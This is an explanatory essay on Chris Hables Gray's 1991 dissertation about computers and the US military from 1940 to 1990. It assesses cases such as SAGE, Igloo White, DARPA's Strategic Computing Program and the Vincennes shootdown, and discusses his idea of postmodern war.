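# Chris Hables Gray's "Computers as Weapons and Metaphors": A 1991 Dissertation on the US Military and Computing, 1940–1990

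## The dissertation, its author and the book that followed

*Computers as Weapons and Metaphors: The US Military 1940–1990 and Postmodern War* is a doctoral dissertation by Chris Hables Gray, an American scholar of war and technology, who completed it at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1991. It covers the half-century in which the United States armed forces steered much of the country's computer research and built the results into their weapons, sensors and command posts. It examines computers both as weapons, or parts of weapons, and as metaphors, since officers and planners borrowed ideas of information, systems and control from the machines and applied them to war. Gray later published a book on the same theme, *Postmodern War* (1997), which is where readers today will most likely find the argument.

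Gray uses "modern war" to mean war as it developed from the 1500s to 1945, with total war as its aim. "Postmodern war" is his name for war since 1945, when nuclear weapons made total war self-defeating and militaries turned to limited, computerised conflict. He constantly uses the word "discourse" to mean the shared vocabulary, images and assumptions through which a group understands a subject and acts on it.

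An example of the last of these appears in *There Will Be War!* (Gray, 1994), an article about science fiction and the Pentagon. It describes a review of a Tom Clancy thriller by Vice Admiral William Ramsey, then deputy commander of the US Space Command. Ramsey thought that the armed services committees in Congress should read the book before they voted money for missile defence. Gray thought the review mattered because Ramsey and Clancy drew on the same stock of images, and funding was at stake.

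### Santa Cruz in the 1980s

Gray earned a bachelor's degree at Stanford in 1975, in an interdepartmental major called "Human Values and Social Change", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Professor Chris Hables Gray*. He earned his doctorate sixteen years later from the History of Consciousness programme at Santa Cruz. A few professors there started it in 1965, the campus's first year, as a graduate humanities programme where students could work across history, philosophy, politics and literary theory. Despite its name, it has little to do with psychology or the brain. For more than a decade it had no faculty appointments of its own.

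By Gray's time the programme had some well-known teachers. Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist who wrote about science, arrived in 1980. UC Santa Cruz Library's *Edges and Ecotones* (2007) calls her position probably the first of its kind in the country. Her 1985 essay "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" used the cyborg, a fusion of organism and machine, as a way to think about politics. The literary critic Fredric Jameson also taught in the programme, and Gray credits him with first using the term "postmodern war", in 1984, to describe Vietnam.

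Gray may well have been a student of Haraway's, but the evidence is thin. Spinuzzi (2010), in the blog review *Reading :: Postmodern War*, writes that the book "apparently" grew out of a dissertation Haraway directed. In UC Santa Cruz's *History of Consciousness Ph.D. Program Alumni*, Gray's entry, under spring 1991, names no adviser. Jennifer Terry's entry, a few months later, names Haraway as one of two advisers, but most entries leave out this information, so its omission from Gray's entry counts for little either way. In the book, Gray credits Haraway with the phrase "hypermodern war" and cites a personal communication of 1991, which shows that they were in touch the year he finished but not who signed the dissertation.

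Paul Edwards, who wrote the best-known rival account of computers and the Cold War, took his doctorate in the same programme as Gray in spring 1988. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, who later wrote a book on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, took hers there in 1993. In the 1994 article Gray thanks a Santa Cruz research group on the cultural study of science and technology, and he borrows part of his analysis from Zoë Sofia, who had written her qualifying essay for the programme in 1983. In that setting it was ordinary to study weapons projects as culture, including the myths and desires behind them, though this would have looked stranger in a department of military history.

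Outside the university, computers and war had become prominent political issues. Edwards (1995), in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, treats the first half of the 1980s as the height of a second Cold War. President Ronald Reagan pushed through large increases in military spending, and the Pentagon tried to restrict trade and scientific exchange in fields it considered sensitive, including computer science. In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a space-based shield against nuclear missiles that would have needed more advanced computers and software than any yet built. That autumn DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the less famous Strategic Computing Program to build machine intelligence for military use. Companies had just begun to sell heavily hyped expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to reach conclusions in a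 narrow field.

Reports also emerged of a long and secret history of computer failures in the early-warning system of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command. People who already feared nuclear war now had reason to fear that a faulty computer might start one. Some computer scientists formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose founding Edwards dates to 1984 and links to opposition to parts of Star Wars and Strategic Computing. According to Edwards, most scientists thought the missile shield was completely unworkable, but the public liked it.

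Edwards and Gray both wrote as critics of the build-up they were studying. Edwards calls the American operations in Grenada and Libya "toy-war skirmishes", and Gray ends his 1994 article by asking how people could make a peaceful world if they cannot even imagine one.

### How Gray worked

The 1994 article is a useful sample of Gray's methods, because he did much of the research for it during the years of the dissertation. It discusses "Futurist II", a 1985 conference at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base where science fiction writers met military personnel and professional futurists to plan for future war. A magazine had reported that the organisers invited forty writers. Gray checked this small point carefully, writing to the writers themselves in the spring of 1989 and telephoning the base the following year. He found that about eleven had been invited and eight had attended, and concluded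 that forty was probably the total number of people in the room. He also established that three writers whom the magazine had listed as attending never came, and that the budget was $44,105.

Gray is less careful when he has a good story. The novelist Robert Heinlein remembered recruiting fellow science fiction writers during the Second World War to work at the naval yard in Philadelphia on defences against kamikaze attacks. L. Sprague de Camp, one of the writers Heinlein named, denied this in a letter to Gray in October 1991, saying he had run a cold room where he tested hydraulic valves and windshield de-icers. Gray went to the naval archives and found the kamikaze reports. He also found a friend of Heinlein's who might have passed material along. On that basis he accepts Heinlein's "basic claim", except for de Camp's involvement.

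The case is circumstantial, and Gray admits that many details lack corroboration. Yet a page later he writes that "clearly", by the 1940s, the discourses of weapons researchers and technically minded science fiction writers "had become one". A few engineers who also wrote fiction and worked in the same city are not enough to support that claim. It may still be true of the 1980s, for which Gray has far better evidence: conferences, book reviews by serving officers, and a cover blurb signed by Reagan for a book in favour of Star Wars.

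### What is known of the dissertation's contents

No open copy of the dissertation seems to be online, so this account of its contents relies on the title and a handful of later citations, two of them by Gray himself. In one note to the 1994 article, he refers readers to the dissertation for an extended discussion of the label "postmodern war". In another, he says he quoted retired commanders there, including Hap Arnold, Omar Bradley, Dwight Eisenhower, Lord Mountbatten and Hyman Rickover, along with groups such as Generals for Nuclear Disarmament. He uses them to support the claim that science has made war so destructive that it no longer makes sense. So the dissertation drew partly on military officers' own arguments against war.

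The other citation comes from Edwards, who cites "Gray 1991", almost certainly the dissertation, when he argues that computers let the armed forces do things they could not do before, changed who held authority and where, and gave planners new methods of analysis. His examples are the real-time control of automated forces, the modelling of military situations, and "smart" weapons. But he cites his own forthcoming book alongside it, so it is unclear how much of the claim he took from Gray.

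This limited evidence establishes only that the dissertation treated computers as a cause of change in military power, argued for a new name for war since 1945, and collected examples of military dissent. The rest of its argument has to be inferred from the articles and the book, including texts Gray wrote or revised years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had fought a televised war against Iraq.

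### From dissertation to book

Gray published on the subject before he had the degree. "The Cyborg Soldier: The US Military and the Postmodern Warrior" appeared in 1989 in *Cyborg Worlds*, a collection that Les Levidow and Kevin Robins edited for Free Association, a London press. A cyborg soldier here is a soldier treated as one part of a weapon system that combines humans and machines. In 1992 the journal *Nomad* printed excerpts from a piece on philosophy and "the implications of postmodern war". An article on Vietnam as the first postmodern war was due in 1994.

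Gray held several fellowships after the doctorate. Alibris' *Chris Hables Gray*, a bookseller's biography, lists one at Oregon State University's humanities centre, a NASA history fellowship, and an Eisenhower fellowship at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. In November 1994 Gray still expected Free Association to publish *Postmodern War*, but Guilford Press published it in New York in 1997, at 314 pages, in a series called "Critical Perspectives". Routledge also published an edition, at 288 pages.

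One passage gives a rough idea of how much of the book goes back to 1991. In the 1994 article, Gray lists fifteen names that other writers had proposed for the new kind of war, such as "permanent war", "technowar" and "pure war", and gives two reasons for preferring "postmodern". The first chapter of the book repeats this passage, in places word for word, but lists twenty-two names. The seven new ones, including "netwar" and "neocortical warfare", all come from works Gray dates to between 1993 and 1995. Gray refers readers of the 1994 article to the dissertation for the longer discussion, so the reasoning is probably from 1991 or earlier. The material about information war, which takes up a good part of the opening chapter, is later.

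The book has three parts, called "The Present", "The Past" and "The Future", in that order. It opens at the 1995 Bosnian peace talks at Wright-Patterson, rather than in 1940 or the 1500s, where a conventional history would have started. American officials there led the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian presidents into what they called the "Nintendo" room and showed them a simulated flight over the disputed land on a large video screen. Gray writes that the promise of total information "was enough to convince the warring presidents". His evidence in the passage is a boast by the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, which shows that the map impressed the Americans but not that it persuaded any of the presidents to sign.

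The chapters in the middle part of the thirteen-chapter book are closest to the dissertation's period, 1940–1990. Chapter 7 covers the Second World War as the point where postmodern war emerged. Chapter 8 pairs Vietnam with the third world war that planners imagined but never fought, and chapter 9 covers "the systems of postmodern war". Chapters 5 and 6, on the art of war and on modern war, go back well before 1940. In the first part, the chapter titles "Military Computerdom" and "The Uses of Science" would also suit the dissertation, but a title is weak evidence of when Gray wrote a chapter.

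The last part is about the future, though not all of it was new. Chapter 10, "The Cyborg Soldier", has the same main title as the 1989 piece. Chapter 11, on American military plans for the millennium, returns to a subject Gray had already covered in the 1994 article, where he cites Air Force and Army planning studies of the 1980s. Chapter 12 is about scientists and soldiers who might be remade for peace, and chapter 13 is about "War and Peace 2000".

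The preface shows that Gray is writing for a cause. According to Spinuzzi, Gray uses it to dispute what he considers a dogma among historians, that history does not progress. Gray thinks it does, but adds that "love and cancer both progress, grow, and spread". He signs off "Love and Rage".

The chapter on Kuwait is the most obvious addition. The dissertation covers the period up to 1990, and the American-led coalition began its war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in January 1991, a few months before Gray graduated. He could have mentioned the war in the dissertation, but could hardly have studied it. Many commentators thought the war began something new. *Business Week*, which Gray quotes, thought it would mark "the transition between two forms of war", and pointed to its high-technology weapons, its computers and communications, and its management of public opinion. Gray replies that none of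 this was new and that the war was "not all that different from Vietnam". He grants that it was new in some ways, but he still dates the change in warfare to 1945, so he treats Kuwait as a late case of a kind of war that was by then more than forty years old.

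## Computers as weapons: the military record from 1940 to 1990

In the first half of his case, Gray claims that military need and money shaped computing and artificial intelligence, and that computers became parts of weapons. The military funding is easy to document, at least for AI. Beusmans and Wieckert (1989), in *Computing, research, and war*, wrote that American AI research had received most of its support from the military since the late 1950s and early 1960s. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, describes DARPA as central to launching computer science research in the United States. But funders do not always decide the direction of research, and an air force can buy a computer because someone persuaded it to, rather than because it needed one. The claim about need therefore has to be checked case by case.

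### Gun control and wartime calculation

An anti-aircraft shell takes several seconds to reach its target, so gunners have to aim at where the aircraft will be. Nobody can calculate that point by hand in time. During the Second World War the Allies built machines to do this, and others to break codes. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, traces the US Air Force's big computer projects of the 1950s to these machines.

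Other machines worked away from the battlefield. Lecture notes from Memorial University list the Harvard Mark I, which calculated artillery tables from 1944, and Britain's Colossus, which was used to attack a German cipher. They also list ENIAC, a 1945 machine that did 5,000 calculations a second but had to be rewired for each new problem.

This is Gray's best evidence for the claim about need. The armed forces had a problem they could state exactly, and engineers built machines to solve it. The gun-aiming devices also support the claim about use, since a gun that depends on a calculator to aim has a computer as one of its parts. ENIAC is weaker evidence on that point because it began operating too late to affect the fighting.

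### SAGE

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the Air Force's computerised defence against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their data, partly over telephone lines, to large buildings called direction centres. Each centre had two vacuum-tube computers, one working and one on standby. The working computer helped operators track and identify aircraft and, if necessary, intercept and destroy them. In *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a Harvard dissertation based on Air Force archives, Volmar (2019) calls SAGE the first real-time, networked system of digital computers with a critical mission.

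In December 1955 the Air Force planned to build 46 SAGE direction centres for $1.161 billion. It built 22, and began closing some before it had opened the last. By 1962 the programme was costing $2 billion a year, and Volmar gives an estimated final cost of $11 billion. The Soviet Union had meanwhile invested in missiles, which SAGE could not stop and which could easily have destroyed the centres. In *The Closed World* (1996), Edwards wrote that SAGE would not have worked against bombers either. He said it was easy to jam and that testers had fudged the results. Volmar accepts the general criticism but thinks Edwards got several facts wrong, including confusing the whole network with the computer inside it.

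In the late 1940s, engineers at MIT were building a computer called Whirlwind, which the Navy's research office was funding as a simulator for training pilots. A review that the Navy commissioned in 1949 was unfavorable. The same year, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the Air Force, newly worried about bombers, became Whirlwind's new sponsor.

In a statement on the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, Edwards says that academic scientists and engineers took the initiative on SAGE. Military money and the Cold War spurred them on, but they supplied both the machines and "a vision and a language of automated command and control". SAGE then helped to reorganise the military, a very traditional institution, around centralised command. If Edwards is right, much of the influence ran from the laboratory to the armed forces.

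Volmar doubts that anybody chose SAGE in the ordinary sense. The Air Force wanted better air defence after 1949, but in his account it did not know it wanted digital computers for this until it already had them. He borrows the "garbage can model" from organisational sociology, in which problems and solutions circulate separately through a large organisation, and people join them mainly because both are at hand when someone has to make a decision. The organisation later explains the decision as if the problem had come first.

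Almost any messy procurement would probably fit this model, and Volmar admits using it to clarify the narrative, not to test a theory. His better evidence is a 1963 field study by Norman Kristy, a RAND Corporation analyst who interviewed officers and technicians at working SAGE sites. Kristy reported that they commonly said SAGE "was designed backward". People had been looking for a use for a new kind of computer at the same time as others were looking for ways to improve air defence. Kristy's interviewees were speaking with hindsight, when the network was already shrinking, but they worked inside the system and had no obvious reason to invent this.

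None of this weakens Gray's claim about money. The Air Force's billions paid to train thousands of programmers and engineers, and helped create what Volmar calls the world's first dedicated software company. Airline booking and air traffic control systems later borrowed from SAGE. According to Tech Monitor, IBM earned more than half its income in the 1950s from defence work. The military shaped computing here on an enormous scale, but largely by accident, since nobody in the Air Force had paid for SAGE in order to create a software industry.

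### Igloo White

The "electronic battlefield" was the Vietnam-era plan to find and strike targets using remote sensors linked to computers. Its largest trial was Operation Igloo White, which the Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through southern Laos.

American forces scattered thousands of sensors along the trail, disguised as twigs, jungle plants and animal droppings. The sensors could detect engine noise from trucks, body heat or the smell of urine. When one detected something, a white "worm" appeared on a gridded map on a screen in Thailand, at the Infiltration Surveillance Center, then the largest building in Southeast Asia. IBM computers there calculated the worm's direction and speed. The centre radioed coordinates to F-4 Phantom jets already patrolling the night sky, and the jets' own computers steered them to the right square of the map.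 The computers in Thailand could also release the bombs, while the pilot just watched. The sequence normally took no more than five minutes, and usually no American saw the target.

The operation cost nearly $1 billion a year. The Air Force claimed that it had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, each carrying about 10,000 pounds of supplies, which would come to some 175,000 tons. Even by that count, the United States spent more than $100,000 for each truck destroyed. The count was probably far too high. According to a 1971 Senate report, which Edwards quotes, the Air Force's claims for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Daytime reconnaissance flights rarely found the wrecks. The North Vietnamese had learned to confuse the sensors with decoys and had brought in anti-aircraft guns. The United States lost three to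 four hundred aircraft in the operation, which also made refugees of 13,000 civilians.

In 1972, after more than four years of this bombing, North Vietnamese forces launched a major offensive inside South Vietnam with tanks and artillery. Edwards treats this as the final proof of failure. The offensive shows that the bombing had not closed the trail, but not how much more might have come down it without the bombing. The truck count is more damaging evidence because it reveals a flaw in the system's design. People were bombing targets they could not see, so they had little idea of what they had hit.

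Edwards takes his account from earlier books by Dickson (1976) and Gibson (1986). Gray also used Gibson's book, so his agreement with Edwards about Vietnam is less independent than it looks.

In this episode, the Air Force used IBM machines to fight in a way that would have been impossible without them. Edwards connects this with the historian Martin van Creveld's work on command, which describes how Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and his assistants ran the air war over North Vietnam from Washington, deciding even the targets and the acceptable weather. Fast communications and data processing made that practical, but they also lengthened the chain between the people deciding and the people who could see what was going on. The episode supports Gray's claim about use and suggests that the machines changed who was in charge, but it offers little evidence that the military shaped computing.

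### The Strategic Computing Program

The program's founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with the argument that American forces had come to depend on smarter weapons to "hold the field against superior numbers". DARPA was offering computers as what officers call a "force multiplier", something that makes a given number of troops or weapons more effective.

DARPA believed that existing computers could not adapt. It cited a recent war in which one side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar and had worked out how to defeat it. Four aircraft would approach together and then split off in four directions, and the radar would jitter around the middle of the group until it lost them all. Programmers back home needed several days to write a fix and fly it out. DARPA wanted machines that could handle such surprises immediately.

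DARPA chose three military applications: a vehicle that drove itself, a "pilot's associate" to help fly a combat aircraft, and a system to help manage a battle for an aircraft carrier group. It had a technology it wanted to build and looked for weapons that would require it. DARPA said openly that each application had to be useful in combat but also had to exert a "pull" on the technology, by demanding progress in vision, speech or expert systems. It also wanted a mix that involved all three services. The budget put the technology first too. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million over five years. Of the $295 million planned for the first three years, more than half was for the underlying technology and only $48 million, about 16 per cent, was for the military applications, although spending on the applications was due to rise quickly later.

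In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act wrongly in situations that nobody anticipated, so commanders should not rely on them where a mistake could be devastating. This is a strong reply to DARPA, which took the radar failure as a reason to build cleverer machines. People had diagnosed and fixed the problem, and a cleverer machine would have had blind spots of its own that an enemy could look for.

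Gray assessed the Strategic Computing program in 1988, when it was four years old and he was still a graduate student. He asked how industry and the universities were contributing to the development of high-technology war, how such weapons affected political and military policy, and what advanced military computing meant for philosophical questions such as how humans define themselves and what war would become. He also insisted that the program was only a small part of the military's work on AI. Its critics were therefore looking at a fraction of military AI, and the program's failure would not have shown that the whole effort had failed.

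DARPA commissioned the program's history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Steven Squires, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted the historians to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues and to write the story as those people saw it. Roland and Shiman refused, and the first contract took eight months to settle. Howard Frank, a later head of the office, decided to cancel the project because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use a critical one. The historians finished the book after the money ran out, so it is not an official history, but they never got full access to DARPA's files.

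Roland and Shiman found that even veterans of Strategic Computing disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements, although most thought it had made a historic contribution to computing. Some of the confusion must have come from the top, since DARPA had seven directors between 1983 and 1993, one of them acting, and reorganised its computing offices in 1986 and again in 1991. Roland and Shiman discuss the self-driving vehicle partly under the heading "The Tyranny of the Demonstration" and expert systems partly under "The Failure to Connect". Their last chapter before the conclusion is "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing", in which supercomputers become the main subject. None of these headings suggests that the program delivered what DARPA had advertised in 1983.

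### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, the most advanced naval air-defence system of its day, used computers to combine radar and other data for the crew.

Early blame fell on the ship's computers. AIList Digest's *does AI kill?* (1988), an issue of a mailing list for AI researchers, reprinted part of a *Washington Post* report of 11 July. In it, military officials said that the computers had wrongly identified the plane as hostile and that the captain, Will Rogers, had believed them. The report said the dead might be the first known victims of "artificial intelligence". Several of the researchers were annoyed. One called it "patently ridiculous" to say that Aegis had an AI component, and another suggested that the passengers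 were victims of "table look-up". More recently, however, Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, discusses Aegis as an example of narrow AI.

The Navy's inquiry then reversed the earlier account. Time reported the leaked findings in *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) cites the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner at 12,950 feet, climbing, at 385 knots when the ship fired its first missile. The crew later reported it at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed". He also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone.

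Two mistakes were mainly responsible for the decision to fire on the airliner. Early on, an operator picked up a military identification signal and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The operator's equipment was still pointed there because it had to be adjusted by hand to follow a moving target. Then, in the last minute or so, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. Navy doctors attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening may unconsciously distort new data to fit that belief. The senior air-defence officer passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. Rogers, who was busy with a gun battle against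 Iranian speedboats, had less than four minutes between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire.

But the inquiry's own findings show that "men not machines" is too simple. The large screens that Rogers and his officers used could not show altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the screens to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays.

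Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about the contact by its original track number, 4474. By then the system had merged the airliner's track with one from another ship, USS *Sides*, and numbered it 4131. It had reassigned 4474 to a distant American jet that was descending to land on a carrier, so Rogers got accurate information about the wrong aircraft. The inquiry's log fits this account quite well. It shows an operator on the *Vincennes* selecting track 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the missiles hit. That track was then 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. The mix-up does not explain every mistaken report, but if Cox is right, the computer system contributed to the captain's mistake even though the sensors were accurate.

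In *War and Information Technology*, written around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Gray repeats an argument he had made for years. He holds that a system includes its operators, so a failure through "so-called human-error" is still a failure of the system. He blames the interface, training that had prepared crews only to fight the Soviet fleet, and a mission that took the ship into Iranian waters. He also says that Rogers fired missiles because he could not trust his short-range guns. In a reply on the same page, James Nugent agrees about the interface and the training but rejects the point about the guns. Navy doctrine was to stop an aircraft as far away as possible, so the ship would have fired missiles first even if every gun had been working. Nugent is convincing on this, and he points out that Gray himself had ruled out the jammed gun as a cause in an earlier paper on Aegis.

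Gray's best point is his claim that the *Vincennes* was in charge that morning because it had the best computer system. A detail from Cox supports this. David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, watched on a less advanced radar as the contact climbed, and judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis had a better picture.

### Which way the influence ran

Wartime gun control is the clearest case of the military shaping computing, because the need came before the machine. SAGE and Strategic Computing are evidence that the military funded computing, but not that military need drove it. In both, people who wanted to build computers found a military use that would get them funded. The armed forces then took up their ideas, most obviously in SAGE, where the Air Force acquired a theory of centralised command along with the hardware. Igloo White and the *Vincennes*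 provide evidence of how computers influenced the people fighting, but little about where computers came from. During Igloo White, officers in Thailand trusted a count that nobody could check. In the Strait of Hormuz, the captain of another ship read his radar correctly but kept quiet because the *Vincennes* had a better computer.

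## Computers as metaphors: how computing changed the idea of war

The second half of Gray's case is about what officers and planners believed, which is harder to check than a budget or a ship's data tapes. Gray argues that computers let the American armed forces keep planning for war after nuclear weapons had made the old idea of war absurd.

Gray starts with total war, in which states mobilise their whole economies and populations and attack the enemy's. He thinks modern war reached this goal in the Second World War, and his book gives as examples the destruction of Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, along with the Nazi death camps. Nuclear weapons then made total war suicidal, but the armed forces and the weapons laboratories remained, and they needed kinds of war they could still fight. They turned to limited wars, wars through proxies, and an arms race in which weapons kept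 improving while the great powers avoided fighting each other. A limited war has to be kept limited, and computers and other information technology seemed to make that control possible.

In *The Crisis of InfoWar*, a 1998 essay for an arts festival, Gray describes a "desperate search" for ways to save war. American planners first tried game theory and crisis management to control nuclear weapons, then the electronic battlefield in Vietnam, then a doctrine of "low-intensity conflict", then the AI weapons of the Star Wars years. The latest attempt when he wrote was "InfoWar", the 1990s idea that armies would fight over and through information systems.

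The list shows that the Pentagon kept adopting doctrines that promised control, but not that anyone adopted them to save war. Gray often writes as if war wanted to survive, but the officers who scattered sensors over Laos were trying to stop trucks. To support his argument, he would need to show that people saw war becoming impossible and chose computers for that reason. The retired commanders he quotes did see the problem, but he quotes them as critics of war, not as advocates of computers.

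People inside and outside the Pentagon did hope, though, that war could be controlled. Reason's *Cybernetic War* (1991), a magazine article from just after the war over Kuwait, held out the "tantalizing promise" that the century might end with some restraint. It also warned that such weapons could make war more likely by insulating civilian leaders from the consequences of their decisions, and might even lead to another form of total war.

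### What the metaphor does

A metaphor, in this argument, is a description taken from computing and applied to something that is not a computer. A planner describes a battle as the collection and processing of information, a headquarters as a control system, and a soldier as a component. The description affects what the planner asks for. If battle is information processing, an army that loses must have lacked information, and the remedy is more sensors and faster computers. Morale and the enemy's willingness to accept losses have no obvious place in the description, so planners tend to leave both out. The planners of Igloo White reasoned in much this way when they treated a supply route as a problem of detecting trucks.

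Some of this language is literal. Officers describe the crew of an Aegis cruiser as processing information because that is what the crew does. Gray's claim is more interesting where the language extends well beyond the machinery. In the 1994 article, Gray quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in a collection on future war that "in a very real sense" human beings are machines, made by information coded in genes. Gray picks Sagan because Sagan was a liberal, not a militarist, and still put information at the centre of life.

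The same article lists three military commonplaces of the 1980s: that "information is the most important force multiplier", that new technology gives the decisive edge in battle, and that armed forces need cyborg soldiers. Gray puts all three in quotation marks but attributes none to a specific officer or document. He instead refers readers to a few Pentagon planning papers and briefings from 1983 to 1987, which he calls "sf as policy".

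The second commonplace has better evidence behind it than Gray gives at that point. DARPA's 1983 plan justified smarter weapons as an answer to larger enemy forces. As early as 1970, Jerry Pournelle and Stefan Possony wrote in *The Strategy of Technology* that technology was "America's manifest destiny". Pournelle had worked on Air Force missile studies before he became a science fiction writer. The first commonplace is much older than computers. Gray traces the high value of information back to Sun Tzu, and dates the belief that people can manage war scientifically to at least the 1500s. So computers cannot have created either idea, but they gave people who already believed in managed war a machine that might make it possible.

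### The cyborg soldier

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the word "cyborg" in a 1960 article about space travel. Clynes used it to mean a "self-regulating man-machine system", and he thought cyborgs would make the best astronauts. Gray applied the word to soldiers in his 1989 chapter, "The Cyborg Soldier". He later cited the chapter on the range of military research, from force fields to Zen and extrasensory perception.

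Gray returned to the subject in the 1997 book. In passages quoted in Eurozine's *Cyborg soldiers and militarised masculinities*, he writes that weapons no longer merely influence the soldier, who is now "(re)programmed to fit integrally into the weapon systems". He divides the soldier into hardware (the physical body), software (habits, skills and discipline) and wetware (the mind and hormones). Armies have always worked on all three, through drill, diet and sometimes amphetamines, but the computer vocabulary makes these methods look like upgrades to one machine. According to the Eurozine article, planners have since gone further. They now treat the weapons as the hardware, the communications network as the software, and the whole human being as the wetware, the weakest part of the system.

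The US Army did try to buy something like this. Jezior (1997), in *The Revolutionized Warfighter Circa 2025*, a paper for the Army War College, describes the future infantryman as a "Warfighter System" and covers everything that soldiers will "wear, carry, and consume". The Army's Land Warrior programme was to be the first stage. According to Brookings' *How to Be All That You Can Be*, the computers and batteries brought the equipment to about 80 pounds, so a soldier on a long march could not carry it along with ordinary packs and rations. The Army ended the programme in 2007 and moved its technology into a successor. The programme is a good example of the metaphor shaping procurement, and of its failure to account for the fact that soldiers, unlike components, get tired.

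Gray's use of "cyborg" is very broad. Gray (2003), in *Posthuman Soldiers in Postmodern War*, includes pilots, people who operate machines at a distance, and "info-cyborgs", a group that ranges from political operatives to clerks. If a clerk at a computer counts, so does nearly everyone in a modern army, and the word no longer distinguishes a new kind of soldier. Marcellus (2003), in a master's thesis on the idea of the cyborg, objects that the combination of human and machine is always a recognisable human with added technology. Land Warrior supports this objection, since its wearers could take it off. But Gray's argument depends on planners designing and judging soldier and machine as a single unit, not on the two merging physically, and Jezior's paper shows at least one Army author treating them this way.

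### Science fiction at Wright-Patterson

Gray's most colourful evidence is "Futurist II", the 1985 Air Force conference that brought in science fiction writers. The conference had a budget of $44,105, about what DARPA planned to spend on Strategic Computing every three hours.

The writers described the meeting in letters to Gray. Susan Shwartz was disturbed to hear about an experiment in which researchers had put a computer chip in a dog's brain, as a step towards doing the same to pilots. An F-15 pilot at the meeting "had a fit", she wrote, but people called her the squeamish one. James Gunn, by contrast, thought the writers had been a humanising influence and had steered the discussion towards ways of preventing war. Joe Haldeman, a Vietnam veteran who edited an anti-war anthology, found the futurists stodgy and the Air Force people "freewheeling-to-gonzo".

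These accounts show that some officers took science fiction seriously enough to pay for it, and that putting chips into pilots' brains was a respectable subject at an Air Force base in 1985. They are poor evidence that science fiction changed what the military did, because Gray does not identify a weapon or a doctrine that came out of the conference. Most of the influence he can document went from the military to fiction. Shwartz wrote a story about linked cyborg clones after attending, and Gray says the Army's self-driving vehicle and the Air Force's computer co-pilot inspired two anthologies, *Super-Tanks* and *Space-Fighters*.

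Gray gives two examples of fiction influencing weapons. In the 1988 election campaign Dan Quayle, the Republican candidate for vice-president, cited Tom Clancy's novel *Red Storm Rising* to support building anti-satellite missiles, though he may well have wanted them before he read it. The physicist Leo Szilard is a much better example, because he read the fiction before doing the work and described its effect on him. By 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, which predicted nuclear war, and within a few years he was working out the physics of chain reactions. When he heard about the splitting of uranium in 1938, he later wrote, everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". None of Gray's examples from the 1980s is as strong. Gray says that science fiction alone does not cause weapons, and that contemporary war is "obscenely over-determined", meaning that it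 has more causes than it needs.

### Why "postmodern"

Gray gives two reasons for the name "postmodern war." First, most military historians use "modern war" for the period from the 1500s to the mid-twentieth century, so the new kind of war that followed needs a new name, and "postmodern" keeps the connection with what came before. Second, descriptions of the postmodern in art, literature, economics and philosophy have enough in common to persuade him that "something systematic" is happening in all of them, and in war too. The common element that matters most to him is the importance of information.

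Gray rejects the rival labels mainly because each covers too little. "Technowar" and "computer war" are about machines, and he thinks more than machines has changed. "Pure war", from the French theorist Paul Virilio and his collaborator Sylvère Lotringer, expresses how deeply war has entered ordinary culture. But Gray says the Second World War was pure, and that war since then has been "impure", with battles that are "confusing, distant, and squalid". He also complains that none of the labels adequately accounts for guerrilla war.

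The first reason is better because it doesn't depend on an interest in postmodernism. The second has only thin support in its source. In *Postmodernism, or the Cultural Logic of Late Capitalism*, the 1984 essay Gray cites, Jameson calls Vietnam the "first terrible postmodernist war" just after a long description of a Los Angeles hotel with a confusing lobby. He is discussing *Dispatches*, Michael Herr's memoir of reporting from Vietnam, and argues that traditional war novels and films could not tell this story. The machine in the passage is the helicopter, and computers and nuclear weapons play no part in it.

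The dates do not match either. Jameson writes that people generally trace the postmodern break to the end of the 1950s or the early 1960s, which fits the Vietnam War but not 1945. Gray admits that writers apply the term unevenly across periods and fields, but he does not explain why war should have become postmodern some fifteen years before architecture did. Bibby, in *The Vietnam War and Postmodernity*, a collection of essays, raises the more basic question of whether a war belongs in a cultural period at all.

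### The break at 1945

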